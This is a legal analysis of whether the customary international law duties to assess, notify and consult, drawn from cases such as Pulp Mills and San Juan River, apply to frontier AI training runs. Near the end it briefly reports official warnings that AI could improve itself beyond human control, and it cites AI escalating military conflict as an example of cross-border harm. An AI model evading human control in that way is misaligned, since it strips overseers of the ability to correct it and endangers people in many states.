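# Duties to assess, notify and consult before AI training runs under customary international law

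## What are the duties to assess, notify and consult, and where do they come from?

Under customary international law, a state that plans or allows an activity with a risk of significant harm to other states must assess that risk before the activity begins. If this impact assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the states that may be harmed and consult them about ways to prevent or reduce the harm. Lawyers call these duties "procedural" to distinguish them from the duty to prevent the harm itself. They call the state where the activity is planned the "state of origin" and the states at risk the "potentially affected states".

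The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, set out the duties to assess, notify and consult in two river disputes, Pulp Mills (Argentina v. Uruguay, 2010) and San Juan River (Costa Rica and Nicaragua, 2015). No international court has applied these duties to training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Whether they apply depends partly on what kind of law they are.

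### How custom forms

Customary international law binds states even when they have not joined a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* defines custom as "unwritten law deriving from practice accepted as law". The Commission is a body of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law. The Assembly took note of the conclusions in 2018 and annexed them to its resolution *Identification of customary international law*, and they are now the usual starting point for identifying custom.

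Under the conclusions, a rule of custom needs two things, and a lawyer has to prove each separately. States must follow a practice that is widespread, representative and consistent, and they must do so out of a sense of legal right or obligation (*opinio juris*), not mere habit. Practice can consist of statutes, court decisions, diplomatic letters or the actions of officials, and sometimes of inaction. It needs no minimum duration, so a rule about a young technology could in principle form within a few years. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it.

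The conduct of private actors does not count as practice, though it may help in assessing what states do. An AI company's published safety policy therefore does not create custom, even if many of its competitors have one. A declaration at a diplomatic conference cannot create custom by itself either, although it can serve as evidence. Judgments of international courts are formally only a "subsidiary means" of determining the rules, but lawyers rely on them heavily because custom has no official text.

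There are two ways to argue that customary international law governs AI training. One is to show that states have developed a practice specific to AI and regard it as law. The other is to show that an older, general rule already covers AI. The argument for a duty to assess training runs is of the second kind and relies on the no-harm rule.

### From a smelter to the Rio Declaration

The no-harm rule obliges a state to use the means available to it to stop activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm to other states. Lawyers usually trace the rule to a dispute over a privately run lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the US border. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains the record of the dispute. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley into the state of Washington. In a 1935 convention,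 Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments referred the rest of the dispute to three arbitrators. Their first decision, in 1938, added $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law.

In the final award of 1941, the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applies when the consequences are serious and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The arbitrators also held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, although a company owned the smelter, and told the Canadian government to make that conduct comply with the rule.

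The award is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air or water pollution, so they reasoned by analogy from US Supreme Court cases between American states. Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage in the 1935 convention and did not dispute the general principle, so the arbitrators heard no argument against it.

The International Court of Justice applied a similar principle in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), which did not involve pollution. On 22 October 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42, as The Spectator reported in *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, because Albania watched that coast so closely. Albania therefore had to notify shipping of the minefield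 and warn the approaching warships. A lookout had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but Albania gave neither warning. The Court based these duties on considerations of humanity, freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states.

This early duty to warn concerned a danger already in place, whereas the modern duty concerns a planned activity. It also depended on the state knowing about the danger. The Court refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but it allowed the injured state to rely on circumstantial evidence, since a victim can rarely investigate inside another state's borders. The same problem of proof would arise with a training run inside a private data centre.

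States turned these precedents into a general statement in June 1972, at a UN conference on the environment in Stockholm. Under Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states, or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. The Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro adopted a second declaration in 1992, with the support of 178 states by the UN's count. Its Principle 2 repeats Principle 21 almost word for word.

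The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) also sets out procedural duties, covering assessment in Principle 17 and notification and consultation in Principle 19. Under Principle 17, states are to carry out an environmental impact assessment, "as a national instrument", when a planned activity needs a national authority's decision and is likely to do significant damage to the environment. The principle does not mention other states. Principle 19 requires states to give potentially affected states prior and timely notification, along with relevant information, about activities that may have a significant adverse environmental effect across borders, and to consult them early and in good faith. Pemmaraju's *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) connects Principle 19 with the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident and the two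 treaties on early notification and assistance that followed it.

Both principles use the word "shall", but the declaration is not a treaty, and under the General Assembly's own account of custom, it could not create law by itself. Court rulings helped establish the duties as law. In its 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the ICJ stated that the general obligation to respect the environment of other states had become part of international law. The judgments of 2010 and 2015 then recognised duties to assess, notify and consult as part of international law too.

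All of the Rio wording concerns the environment. The older principle is not limited to the environment, since Corfu Channel was about mines and ships. Anyone who wants to extend the duties to AI will therefore prefer to start from the older principle.

### What due diligence requires

Under international law, the duty to prevent harm is a duty of due diligence, which means that a state must make proper efforts to prevent harm. A state that has done so has not broken the rule, even if harm occurs.

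The idea was already disputed in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Britain argued that a government owes only the care it ordinarily takes in its domestic affairs, while the United States argued for diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the matter and the strength of the state. The arbitrators leaned towards the American view and criticised Britain for overlooking its obligation to amend its laws where they were insufficient. By that reasoning, a government cannot defend itself by saying that its own laws give it no power over a dangerous activity.

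The fullest modern account is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), or the ILC Prevention Articles. The Commission describes the required care as that "expected of a good Government", which makes reasonable efforts to inform itself about the risk, adopts policies against it in good time, writes them into law and enforces them. The care must be proportional to the hazard, so an activity that could end in disaster calls for stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement. The Commission expects less of poorer states than of rich ones, but it expects some vigilance from every state. Care that was reasonable at one time may not be later, and the Commission expects states to keep up with technological change.

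States have occasionally admitted to a lack of due diligence. Switzerland did so over its regulation of the pharmaceutical industry, after a fire at a Sandoz chemical plant polluted the Rhine in 1986. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, treats due diligence as a general standard with special versions in environmental, cybersecurity and human rights law. In Besson's account, how strict the standard is depends on factors including the state's knowledge of the risk and its control over the source.

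The procedural duties are part of this standard. In its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence includes assessing risks and, "as appropriate", notifying and consulting other states. A government that has never looked into a risk will struggle to show that it took proper care against it.

### The Prevention Articles, the Espoo Convention and the climate opinions

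Lawyers who argue about these duties keep returning to the same few texts, which differ a good deal in legal force.

The Prevention Articles came from a project on harm from activities that international law does not prohibit, which the Commission put on its agenda in 1978. Under the articles, a state must require prior authorisation for activities that risk significant transboundary harm, base its decision on an assessment of that harm, and then notify and consult the states at risk. The Commission found a precedent for assessment in the Trail case, where scientists tracked a smelter's fumes for more than two years before the arbitrators settled its permanent operating rules. That study took place after the damage had occurred, whereas the articles require an assessment before the state authorises the activity.

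The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) shows no treaty resulting from them by that year. They are uneven evidence of custom because the Commission both records and develops the law, so an article may restate what states already accept or may be the Commission's own proposal. The articles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which is an awkward limit for software.

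The Espoo Convention, by contrast, is binding, but only on its parties. States adopted this UN Economic Commission for Europe treaty on cross-border environmental impact assessment in Espoo, Finland, in 1991 (UN Today, *When decisions cross borders*). It entered into force on 10 September 1997 and has 45 parties, including the European Union (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2020). An appendix lists the kinds of project that need attention, such as oil refineries, thermal power stations and plants that enrich nuclear fuel. AI training is not on the list, and neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers work, is a party. The convention is useful here mainly as an example of how states organise such assessments.

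The most recent authorities are two advisory opinions on climate change. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which hears disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, delivered the first in May 2024 at the request of a group of small island states. That opinion interprets what the convention requires of its parties. The ICJ delivered the second on 23 July 2025 at the request of the General Assembly, and it covers custom as well as treaties. Advisory opinions are not binding, but states and courts give them considerable weight as statements of existing law.

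In its 2025 opinion, the ICJ confirmed that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is customary law and extends to global environmental concerns. The duty therefore applies to states that never joined the climate agreements, as UNRIC pointed out in its summary of the opinion, *Climate*. The judges also drew on the ITLOS opinion when they called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent".

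### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its development begins in a data centre, a site with many thousands of specialised chips and the electricity and cooling to run them. In pre-training, the developer passes an enormous amount of text, computer code and often images through the model. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in the data. This takes weeks or months and produces a model that has broad knowledge but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

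Post-training makes the pre-trained model more useful. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its responses, and problems in fields like programming and mathematics where a computer can check the result. The model learns to follow instructions, refuse some requests, use software tools and carry out long tasks. For these purposes, lawyers would have to define a frontier training run as the whole computation, from pre-training through post-training.

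Companies often use a finished model internally before releasing it, for instance to write code or help with research on its successor, and they may never release it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them withdraw the model later. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies. The stages also overlap, because staff test and use unfinished versions and companies continue training models they have already released.

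Private companies carry out most AI training runs, but the duties bind states. The same was true in the Trail Smelter arbitration, which concerned a privately owned smelter. When an activity is private, the Prevention Articles require the state only to set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it, so the government need not carry out the tests itself.

How much a government must know about such a company was contentious while the Commission was drafting the articles. Pemmaraju, who guided the drafting in its last years, recalls the worries of developing countries after the gas disaster at Bhopal, India, where a company headquartered in the United States controlled the chemical plant and understood its dangers better than the host state could. A 1989 draft would have made a state accountable only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. Under the final commentary, the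 test is whether the state knew or should have known that the activity carried a risk of significant harm. The duty also includes looking for such activities, according to the commentary, so a government gains little by not asking what its companies are training.

The harder problem is that states built these duties around rivers and factories, with a known source of harm and a neighbour downstream or downwind, and a training run is a different kind of activity. At Trail, investigators could measure the sulphur dioxide in the air at Northport, thirteen miles from the smelter. A training run also has ordinary environmental effects, since it uses electricity and water and causes emissions, but the harms that worry other governments come from what the model can do. The run's main product is a file of numbers that may stay harmlessly in storage or be in use in nearly every country within days.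 Before the run starts, the developer cannot say exactly which abilities the model will have, and much of the possible harm depends on what other people, or the model acting as an agent, later do with them. A government applying these duties to a training run would have to assess effects that are uncertain in both kind and size, and work out whom to notify when every state may be affected.

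## How does the Court's three-step test work?

The International Court of Justice set out its test on 16 December 2015, when it decided two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua in a single judgment. The test puts the duties to assess, notify and consult in a fixed order and adds a preliminary check for risk. The Court developed this sequence from its 2010 judgment in Pulp Mills, which rested mostly on a treaty.

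### Two mills on the River Uruguay

A 1975 treaty governs what Argentina and Uruguay may each do to the River Uruguay, which they share as a border. According to the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a country planning works that could affect the river must inform a joint commission. The commission has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. If it decides that damage is possible, or cannot agree, the planning country must notify its neighbour and supply enough technical data for the neighbour to judge the likely effects. The neighbour has 180 days to reply. If it objects, the two have another 180 days to negotiate, after which either can go to the Court.

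Uruguay bypassed this procedure twice. The Spanish firm ENCE had formed a company to build a pulp mill near Fray Bentos, and in July 2002 that company gave the Uruguayan authorities an environmental impact assessment. The commission asked Uruguay for a copy in October 2002 and again in April 2003. Uruguay sent only a summary for public release, which the commission found inadequate. Despite two more requests for information, Uruguay authorised the mill on 9 October 2003. Argentina received the assessment on 27 October and the environment ministry's whole file in November. The commission then stopped working for more than six months because the two countries could not agree on how to consult each other.

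The second mill belonged to the Finnish company Botnia, which applied in March 2004 to build a few kilometres downstream of the ENCE site. The commission asked Uruguay for information about this project too but received no documents. Uruguay authorised the Botnia mill on 14 February 2005, allowed the company to clear the site in April and approved a port for the mill in July. It sent Argentina the file between August 2005 and January 2006, starting about six months after the authorisation. Argentina brought the case on 4 May 2006. ENCE gave up its site that September, but the Botnia mill started operating on 9 November 2007, more than two years before the judgment.

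The Court held that a state must inform the commission as soon as its plan is detailed enough for a preliminary assessment, and in any event before the initial authorisation. The information does not have to amount to a full impact assessment at that point. The Court rejected Uruguay's argument that the commission could not judge a plan until all the technical data existed, which might be after the initial authorisation. The companies had spoken to the commission themselves, but the Court did not count this because the duty to inform fell on Uruguay.

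The full assessments had to reach Argentina before Uruguay decided whether the projects were environmentally acceptable. In the Court's view, this would let Argentina help ensure that the assessments were complete. Uruguay had followed its own legislation on impact assessment, but a state cannot use domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. The Court also faulted Uruguay for authorising construction while the two countries were still negotiating.

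The International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, and by eleven votes to three that it had not broken its duties to protect the river. The judges treated these as separate questions, so a state can be responsible for breaking one kind of duty, such as the duty to notify, even if it meets the other.

Nearly all of this was treaty law, since the Court had jurisdiction only over the 1975 treaty and used general international law to help interpret its article on pollution. The Court said states had accepted the practice of impact assessment so widely that it "may now be considered a requirement under general international law". The requirement applies where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, particularly on a shared resource. A state that skipped the assessment would also fail to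 show due diligence.

Lawyers often cite this passage, but the Court offered little evidence for it and gave no examples of the practice it relied on. As in the Trail Smelter arbitration, nobody argued against the basic duty. Uruguay had accepted that it needed an assessment and disputed only what the assessment should contain, which the Court left largely to each state.

### The dredging and the road

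Five years later, in *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), the International Court of Justice set out the duty to assess as a sequence of three steps. The disputes concerned a river that runs about 205 km from Lake Nicaragua to the Caribbean. The water belongs to Nicaragua, and along the lower part of the river Costa Rica's territory begins at the right bank. Near the coast the river divides into the Colorado River, which carries about 90 per cent of the water through Costa Rica, and the Lower San Juan, which carries the rest to the sea.

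On 18 October 2010, Nicaragua began dredging the Lower San Juan to make it easier to navigate. It also dug a channel through a disputed wetland and sent soldiers there. Costa Rica sued a month later. The Court decided that the wetland was Costa Rican and treated Nicaragua's actions there as a breach of sovereignty. That left only the dredging in Nicaragua's own territory to consider under environmental law.

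In December 2010, Costa Rica started building a road on its side of the border. It was planned to run for nearly 160 km, including 108.2 km along the river. Nicaragua sued over the road on 22 December 2011, and the Court joined the two cases in 2013. Each country was now accusing the other of failing to assess, notify and consult, so neither had much reason to deny that these duties existed. They broadly agreed on the duties and argued about whether the facts had triggered them.

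The Court's test, in paragraph 104 of the judgment, works as follows:

1. Before starting an activity that could adversely affect the environment of another state, the state of origin must find out whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. One way to do this is a preliminary assessment.
2. If there is such a risk, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment. It has to do so before the project begins.
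3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the potentially affected state and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide on measures to prevent or reduce the risk.

The threshold rises at each stage. A state must make a check if an activity could have adverse effects, carry out an assessment if there is a risk of significant harm, and notify if the assessment confirms that risk. The closing words about necessity add another condition, which a state might invoke by arguing that it already knew which precautions to take and had nothing to consult about.

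The Court also widened the duty. In Pulp Mills it had spoken of industrial activities, but it now said the underlying principle applies to proposed activities in general. It needed to because one of the projects was a road. It still described the harm as harm to another state's environment.

### Why the dredging passed and the road failed

Costa Rica mainly feared that the dredging would draw water away from the Colorado River and damage a protected wetland. Nicaragua's 2006 study of the project examined the effects on Nicaragua's own environment, but it also concluded that the dredging would not significantly affect the Colorado's flow. Costa Rica objected that the study ignored its wetlands, and cited a 2011 report by an advisory mission under the Ramsar Convention, the international treaty on wetlands, which it said confirmed the gap. Nicaragua replied that the report was an unfinished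 draft.

The Court reviewed the evidence, including testimony from experts on both sides, and found that the dredging planned in 2006 carried no risk of significant transboundary harm. Nicaragua therefore had no duty to Costa Rica to carry out an impact assessment, and without a duty to assess there was no duty to notify or consult. The Court did not rule on the quality of the study. The actual effects seem to have been small. Nicaragua estimated that the dredging diverted less than 2 per cent of the water flowing into the Colorado, and Costa Rica offered no higher figure.

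Costa Rica had a weaker defence for its road. Its lawyers told the Court that the government had made a preliminary assessment when it decided to build and had concluded there was no risk of significant harm. They produced no evidence of this assessment, so the judges evaluated the risk themselves, as it stood at the end of 2010.

The Court looked at the project's size, location and surroundings. About half of the riverside stretch was completely new, and about half lay within 100 metres of the bank, in some places within 5 metres. Almost a quarter of the route crossed land that had been forest, and much of the construction was on slopes, from which soil could wash into the river. Hurricanes, tropical storms and earthquakes could make the erosion worse. The road also passed through one protected wetland and close to another. On these facts, the Court held that there was a risk of significant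 harm and that Costa Rica should have assessed it.

Costa Rica also argued that it needed no assessment because it had issued an emergency decree in February 2011 over Nicaragua's occupation of the disputed wetland. The Court answered that an exemption in Costa Rican law could not change a duty under international law. It also saw no emergency that justified building immediately, since the road would take years to finish, served only part of the area and was already under construction when Costa Rica issued the decree. The Court did not decide whether a genuine emergency could ever excuse a state from the duty. A government that wanted to speed up a training run for national security reasons could try to argue that one does.

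Finally, Costa Rica pointed to several environmental studies it had produced between 2012 and 2015. These came too late, because they examined damage from stretches of road already built and did not evaluate the risk of future harm. The most important of them appeared about three years after construction began. The Court found unanimously that Costa Rica had failed to do the required assessment.

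However, Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused significant harm. The experts estimated that the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the sediment in the river. Costa Rica had therefore broken the duty to assess but not the duty to prevent harm.

The two findings are hard to reconcile completely. For the road, the Court asked what risk existed before construction, and later evidence of limited damage did not change its finding against Costa Rica. For the dredging, it relied partly on experts who gave their opinions years after the work had started. The best explanation is probably that Nicaragua had at least done a study beforehand. Even so, the reasoning encourages a state that has not looked into a risk to argue afterwards that none existed.

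Dugard (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, warned against this kind of hindsight. He thought that the duty to assess should be a separate duty, because a state could otherwise use the absence of proven harm to show that it had never needed to take care. Costa Rica had chosen Dugard because the Court had no Costa Rican member, and his criticism favoured Costa Rica's claim about the dredging. His argument about hindsight is still convincing, because an assessment is meant to discover a risk before anyone knows how the project will turn out.

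### The missing ruling on notification

Nicaragua also complained that Costa Rica had not notified or consulted it about the road. Costa Rica replied that it had invited Nicaragua to consultations and that Nicaragua had not taken part. The International Court of Justice repeated that a state must notify and consult if an assessment confirms a risk, but it did not examine whether Costa Rica had done so, because Costa Rica had never carried out the assessment.

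A government that makes an honest assessment, finds a serious risk and tells nobody has clearly broken the duty to notify. Oddly, a government that breaks the duty to assess by making no assessment at all may avoid any finding about notification. This happened in the road case, where the Court did not rule on notification because Costa Rica had failed to make an assessment.

*Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2016), a case note published by the American Society of International Law, offers a more generous reading, in which the Court presumably did not mean that Costa Rica was free to say nothing, and the failure to assess already implied a failure to notify. This is sensible, but the judgment contains no such finding. The omission matters to the neighbouring state because a government can complete an assessment without showing it to anyone abroad. Notification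 gives the neighbour information and a chance to respond.

### Who decides whether there is a risk?

The order of the steps has also drawn criticism. According to the case note, the Court did not explain how it had derived that order from customary law or why it was good policy. Costa Rica and Nicaragua had agreed on a simpler rule, under which a state must notify and consult about activities that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm. That rule did not make notification depend on the result of an assessment.

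Neil Craik, who wrote a 2008 book on the international law of environmental impact assessment, argues that the sequence neglects the duty to cooperate and lets the state of origin judge its own case. The disagreement is partly about what the procedural duties are for. A state can reasonably take the early steps alone if the duties exist only to make it careful, but if they also exist to make states cooperate, the neighbour should have a say in whether there is a risk.

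There are practical reasons to involve the neighbour early. The state of origin often wants a project's jobs and revenue, which gives it an incentive to find no risk. It may also know little about conditions across the border, such as which communities depend on the water. If it wrongly concludes that the risk is insignificant, the process ends, and the neighbour may never learn that anyone considered the question.

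The 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay avoids much of this problem because a joint commission carries out the screening, and the planning country has to notify its neighbour if the commission's members cannot agree. The Espoo Convention also places notification before the assessment, so that the affected state can take part in it. In Pulp Mills, the Court itself said that notification should help the other country ensure that the assessment was complete. A neighbour has less opportunity to do this if it hears about a project only after an assessment has confirmed the risk.

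Donoghue (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue*, objected on different grounds, starting from the general duty to exercise due diligence in preventing significant harm. The case note reports that she doubted custom contained the specific duties the Court had formulated on impact assessment, notification and consultation. Her approach makes the law less definite, which could help a state that wants to do as little as possible, but it also removes the fixed order of the Court's steps. Due diligence could require a state to contact its neighbour before any assessment was complete if a careful government would need the neighbour's data to work out whether a risk existed.

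Some of the confusion goes back to *Pulp Mills*. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, attributes it to the Court linking the procedural duties to due diligence in some passages but focusing on the treaty in others. The ambiguity carried over into the 2015 judgment. It matters in practice because a lawyer who sees notification as part of due diligence will treat its timing as flexible, while one who sees it as a separate duty will look for a definite moment when it begins.

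### What can be said for the sequence

The order of the Court's steps does have advantages. Governments approve many projects, and most pose no serious danger to other countries. If every possible effect required formal notice, foreign ministries would receive many notices they had no reason to read. Screening lets them concentrate on the projects that matter. A neighbour can also respond more usefully to an assessment than to an outline of a plan.

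The ILC Prevention Articles follow the same order, so it did not originate with the Court. Under the articles, however, a state with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of significant harm can ask the state of origin to notify it, and the state of origin must explain its reasons if it refuses. The 2015 test lacks this safeguard, which would meet part of Craik's objection without requiring notice of every project.

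If a dispute reaches a court, the judges can overrule the state of origin's screening. The Court required "an objective evaluation of all the relevant circumstances", and made its own when Costa Rica could not document one. A government that expects such review has good reason to keep written records of its screening. But the review comes late. The Court ruled on the road five years after construction began, when Costa Rica had already built much of it.

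States can also do more than the test requires. During the hearings, Nicaragua promised to conduct a new study before any substantial expansion of its dredging, and to notify and consult Costa Rica as part of that process. The judgment does not prevent a state from contacting its neighbours while it is still assessing a project.

The three-step test works best when the neighbouring state can see the activity for itself. Nicaragua could see the road being built beside its own river, so it knew about the work without being notified. Under the same test, the government of the country where an AI developer works would decide whether a training run posed a significant risk, and other governments might not even know about the run.

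### The Silala case

The Court returned to notification in Silala (Chile v. Bolivia), decided on 1 December 2022. The Silala is a small river that rises in Bolivia and flows into Chile. Chile complained that Bolivia had planned and built works near the river without notifying or consulting it. The works included a fish farm, a military post and several houses.

Chile wanted Bolivia to give notice of activities that might affect the river. The Court set a higher threshold, holding that customary law requires countries that share a river to notify and consult each other about planned activities that pose a risk of significant harm. Chile lost because it had not shown, or even alleged, that Bolivia's works posed a risk of any harm. The Court also declined to recognise as custom the broader duty in the 1997 UN treaty on international watercourses to exchange information about planned measures.

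The ruling makes it harder for a state to demand information simply because an activity might affect it. But the Court tied the duty to notify to the risk itself, and did not say that an assessment must first confirm that risk. A state in Nicaragua's position could use this wording to argue that its neighbour owed it notice even though the neighbour had made no assessment. The Court did not have to consider that argument in Silala, because there was no significant risk.

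## Do these duties apply to AI training at all?

Existing law easily covers some effects of a training run. If a data centre drew so much water from a shared river that the country downstream might suffer, the host government would have to assess the risk, as Costa Rica should have done for its road. The data centre's greenhouse gas emissions also come under the duty of prevention that the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2025. The law is harder to apply to harm from what the finished model can do, such as helping someone shut down another country's power grid or make a biological weapon.

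To bring that kind of harm under the duties to assess, notify and consult, a lawyer has to argue by analogy. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A state must take proper care to stop activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm to other states. (Settled for environmental harm.)
2. This duty also covers significant harm that is not environmental. (Arguable.)
3. Proper care includes assessing the risk beforehand and, if the assessment confirms it, notifying and consulting the states at risk. (Settled for environmental harm, arguable for other harm.)
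4. Training a frontier model can create a risk of significant harm in other states. (Arguable, and dependent on the model.)
5. A state must regulate private companies whose activities create such a risk. (Settled for environmental harm.)
6. A state must therefore ensure that someone assesses a risky training run before it begins, and must notify and consult other states if the assessment confirms the risk. (Arguable.)

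"Settled" here means that the International Court of Justice has stated the rule and few lawyers dispute it. "Arguable" means that existing authority supports the claim but a court could reasonably reject it. A claim that states already recognise a duty specific to AI training would be speculative, because its supporters would still have to produce evidence of state practice.

### Harm beyond the environment

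The International Court of Justice's 2015 ruling on the San Juan River (*Judgment of 16 December 2015*) only partly supports applying these duties to AI training. The judges extended the duty to assess beyond industrial activities, so a government cannot escape it by saying that training a model is not an industrial activity. But they kept the limit to environmental harm. They wrote of activities that could affect "the environment of another State", and they referred to "the customary international law of the environment" when they found that Nicaragua had not breached its procedural duties.

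In one broader passage, the judges recorded that both countries accepted a duty to assess activities that risk "significant harm to other States, particularly" in areas with shared environmental conditions. The word "particularly" suggests that the duty might also apply elsewhere. However, the judges were describing what the two governments agreed on, and both governments were thinking about a river.

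Older authority gives more support for applying these duties to AI training. In *‘Handle with Care’*, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that general international law already requires states to take care in designing, developing and using AI. They wrote the chapter in 2021 for a handbook on warfare, so most of their examples are narrower systems such as facial recognition and autonomous weapons. They rely on two customary duties that lawyers often treat as one.

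The duty from the Corfu Channel case forbids a state from knowingly letting its territory be used against the rights of other states. It can protect any right, not only environmental ones. But in Coco and Dias's account, a state breaches it only once someone has violated another state's rights, and a training run does not do that by itself. The no-harm rule fits a planned activity better, because it covers lawful activities and applies as soon as there is a risk, but the modern cases on it are nearly all environmental. The argument about AI therefore depends on combining the Corfu Channel duty's broad scope with the no-harm rule's application from the moment a risk arises.

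Coco and Dias argue that the no-harm rule has always covered more than environmental harm. They trace its origins to disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. The International Law Commission also defined harm broadly in its commentary on the Prevention Articles, listing damage to health, industry, property and agriculture as well as the environment. Under that definition, deaths in a foreign hospital after a power failure would count as harm.

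Whether the harm must be physical is also disputed. The Prevention Articles cover only physical consequences, which would leave out election interference or a fall in share prices. Coco and Dias reply that the Commission adopted this limit for practical purposes, and that states have treated some non-physical losses as harm, including lost revenue, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. They also cite a 1936 treaty that requires its parties to prevent broadcasts from their territory that incite war. These examples come from particular treaties, cases and liability schemes, so they are weak evidence of a general rule. Coco and Dias also quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, then the Commission's rapporteur, who denied in 1983 that the topic was only ecological, but he was still describing physical uses of territory. The dispute matters less for the most feared harms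 from frontier models, such as an engineered disease or a failed power grid, because these would be physical. A court would still have to accept that training the model was a cause of the damage.

### Where the duty to assess comes from

Even if the no-harm rule applies beyond the environment, the duty to assess might not apply there. Whether it does depends on a question on which two of the judges in the San Juan River cases disagreed.

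Dugard held that custom contains an independent duty to carry out an impact assessment. He cited the Commission's 2001 finding that some 70 developing countries had some form of legislation on impact assessment, and treaties on biodiversity, the sea and Antarctica that recognise the duty. He also noted that a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal had called it a general obligation under custom. All of this evidence concerns the environment, and if the duty rests on state practice in that field, it probably extends no further.

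Donoghue started from the equality of states. A state may build what it likes on its own territory, but it may not ignore the effects on a neighbour with equal rights, though that neighbour has no veto. She concluded that the state must exercise due diligence at every phase of a project, including planning. She doubted that custom contains a separate rule on impact assessment, but thought a state would be "hard pressed" to explain why it went ahead with a risky project without an assessment. She was writing about environmental harm, but the equality of states matters just as much for other kinds of danger.

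Dugard's duty has definite content, but it may cover only the environment. Donoghue's is easier to extend to AI, though it gives a government more room to argue about what it requires. Her approach is still the sounder basis for AI duties, because the Court itself said that to fulfil its obligation of due diligence, a state must check for risk. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, reads the Pulp Mills judgment as linking notification to due diligence as well.

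This approach also has a drawback, because Donoghue insisted that a court needs evidence of state practice before it requires specific procedures. She would probably accept that a careful government assesses a dangerous training run beforehand, but reject the claim that custom already requires formal notice of one. The duty to assess is therefore easier to extend to AI than the duties to notify and consult.

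Coco and Dias's own position is less helpful on timing, because they believe that a state breaches the no-harm rule only after harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it. This is hard to reconcile with the road case, in which Costa Rica breached the duty to assess although Nicaragua could not prove significant harm. Donoghue explains the result better, because in her view carelessness during planning can be a breach even if no harm follows.

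### Can training a model harm another state?

Most harm from a model's abilities comes after training, when the model is in use. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives examples of how this harm can cross borders. An Australian mayor considered suing the American company OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. A Southeast Asian firm's medical chatbot, built on an American model, might give patients wrong information, and the law does not settle whether the American developer would share responsibility. The most serious examples are catastrophes that no single state could handle, such as a military conflict started or escalated by an AI system.

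Only harm on a much larger scale than the mayor's would plausibly trigger a duty between states. Tran's main concern is compensation, partly because some harms appear only when people use a system and no advance study can reliably predict them. This is a good reason to expect assessments to miss some harms but a weaker reason not to do them, since due diligence requires a proper effort rather than a correct prediction.

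Governments are also finding it harder to claim ignorance of the risk. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI may be approaching the point where it can improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

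The Commission's test is whether a state knew or should have known of a risk. A government that hosts frontier developers would struggle to claim it had never heard these warnings, although they do not show that any particular training run is dangerous.

### Precaution and the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make an argument that does not depend on the no-harm rule. They accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, and argue that states developed the precautionary principle for this kind of situation. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action when the harm could be serious and irreversible.

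Druzin and colleagues regard precaution as a general principle of international law, not limited to the environment. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states not to kill people and to protect them from threats to their lives. They conclude that states are legally obliged to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

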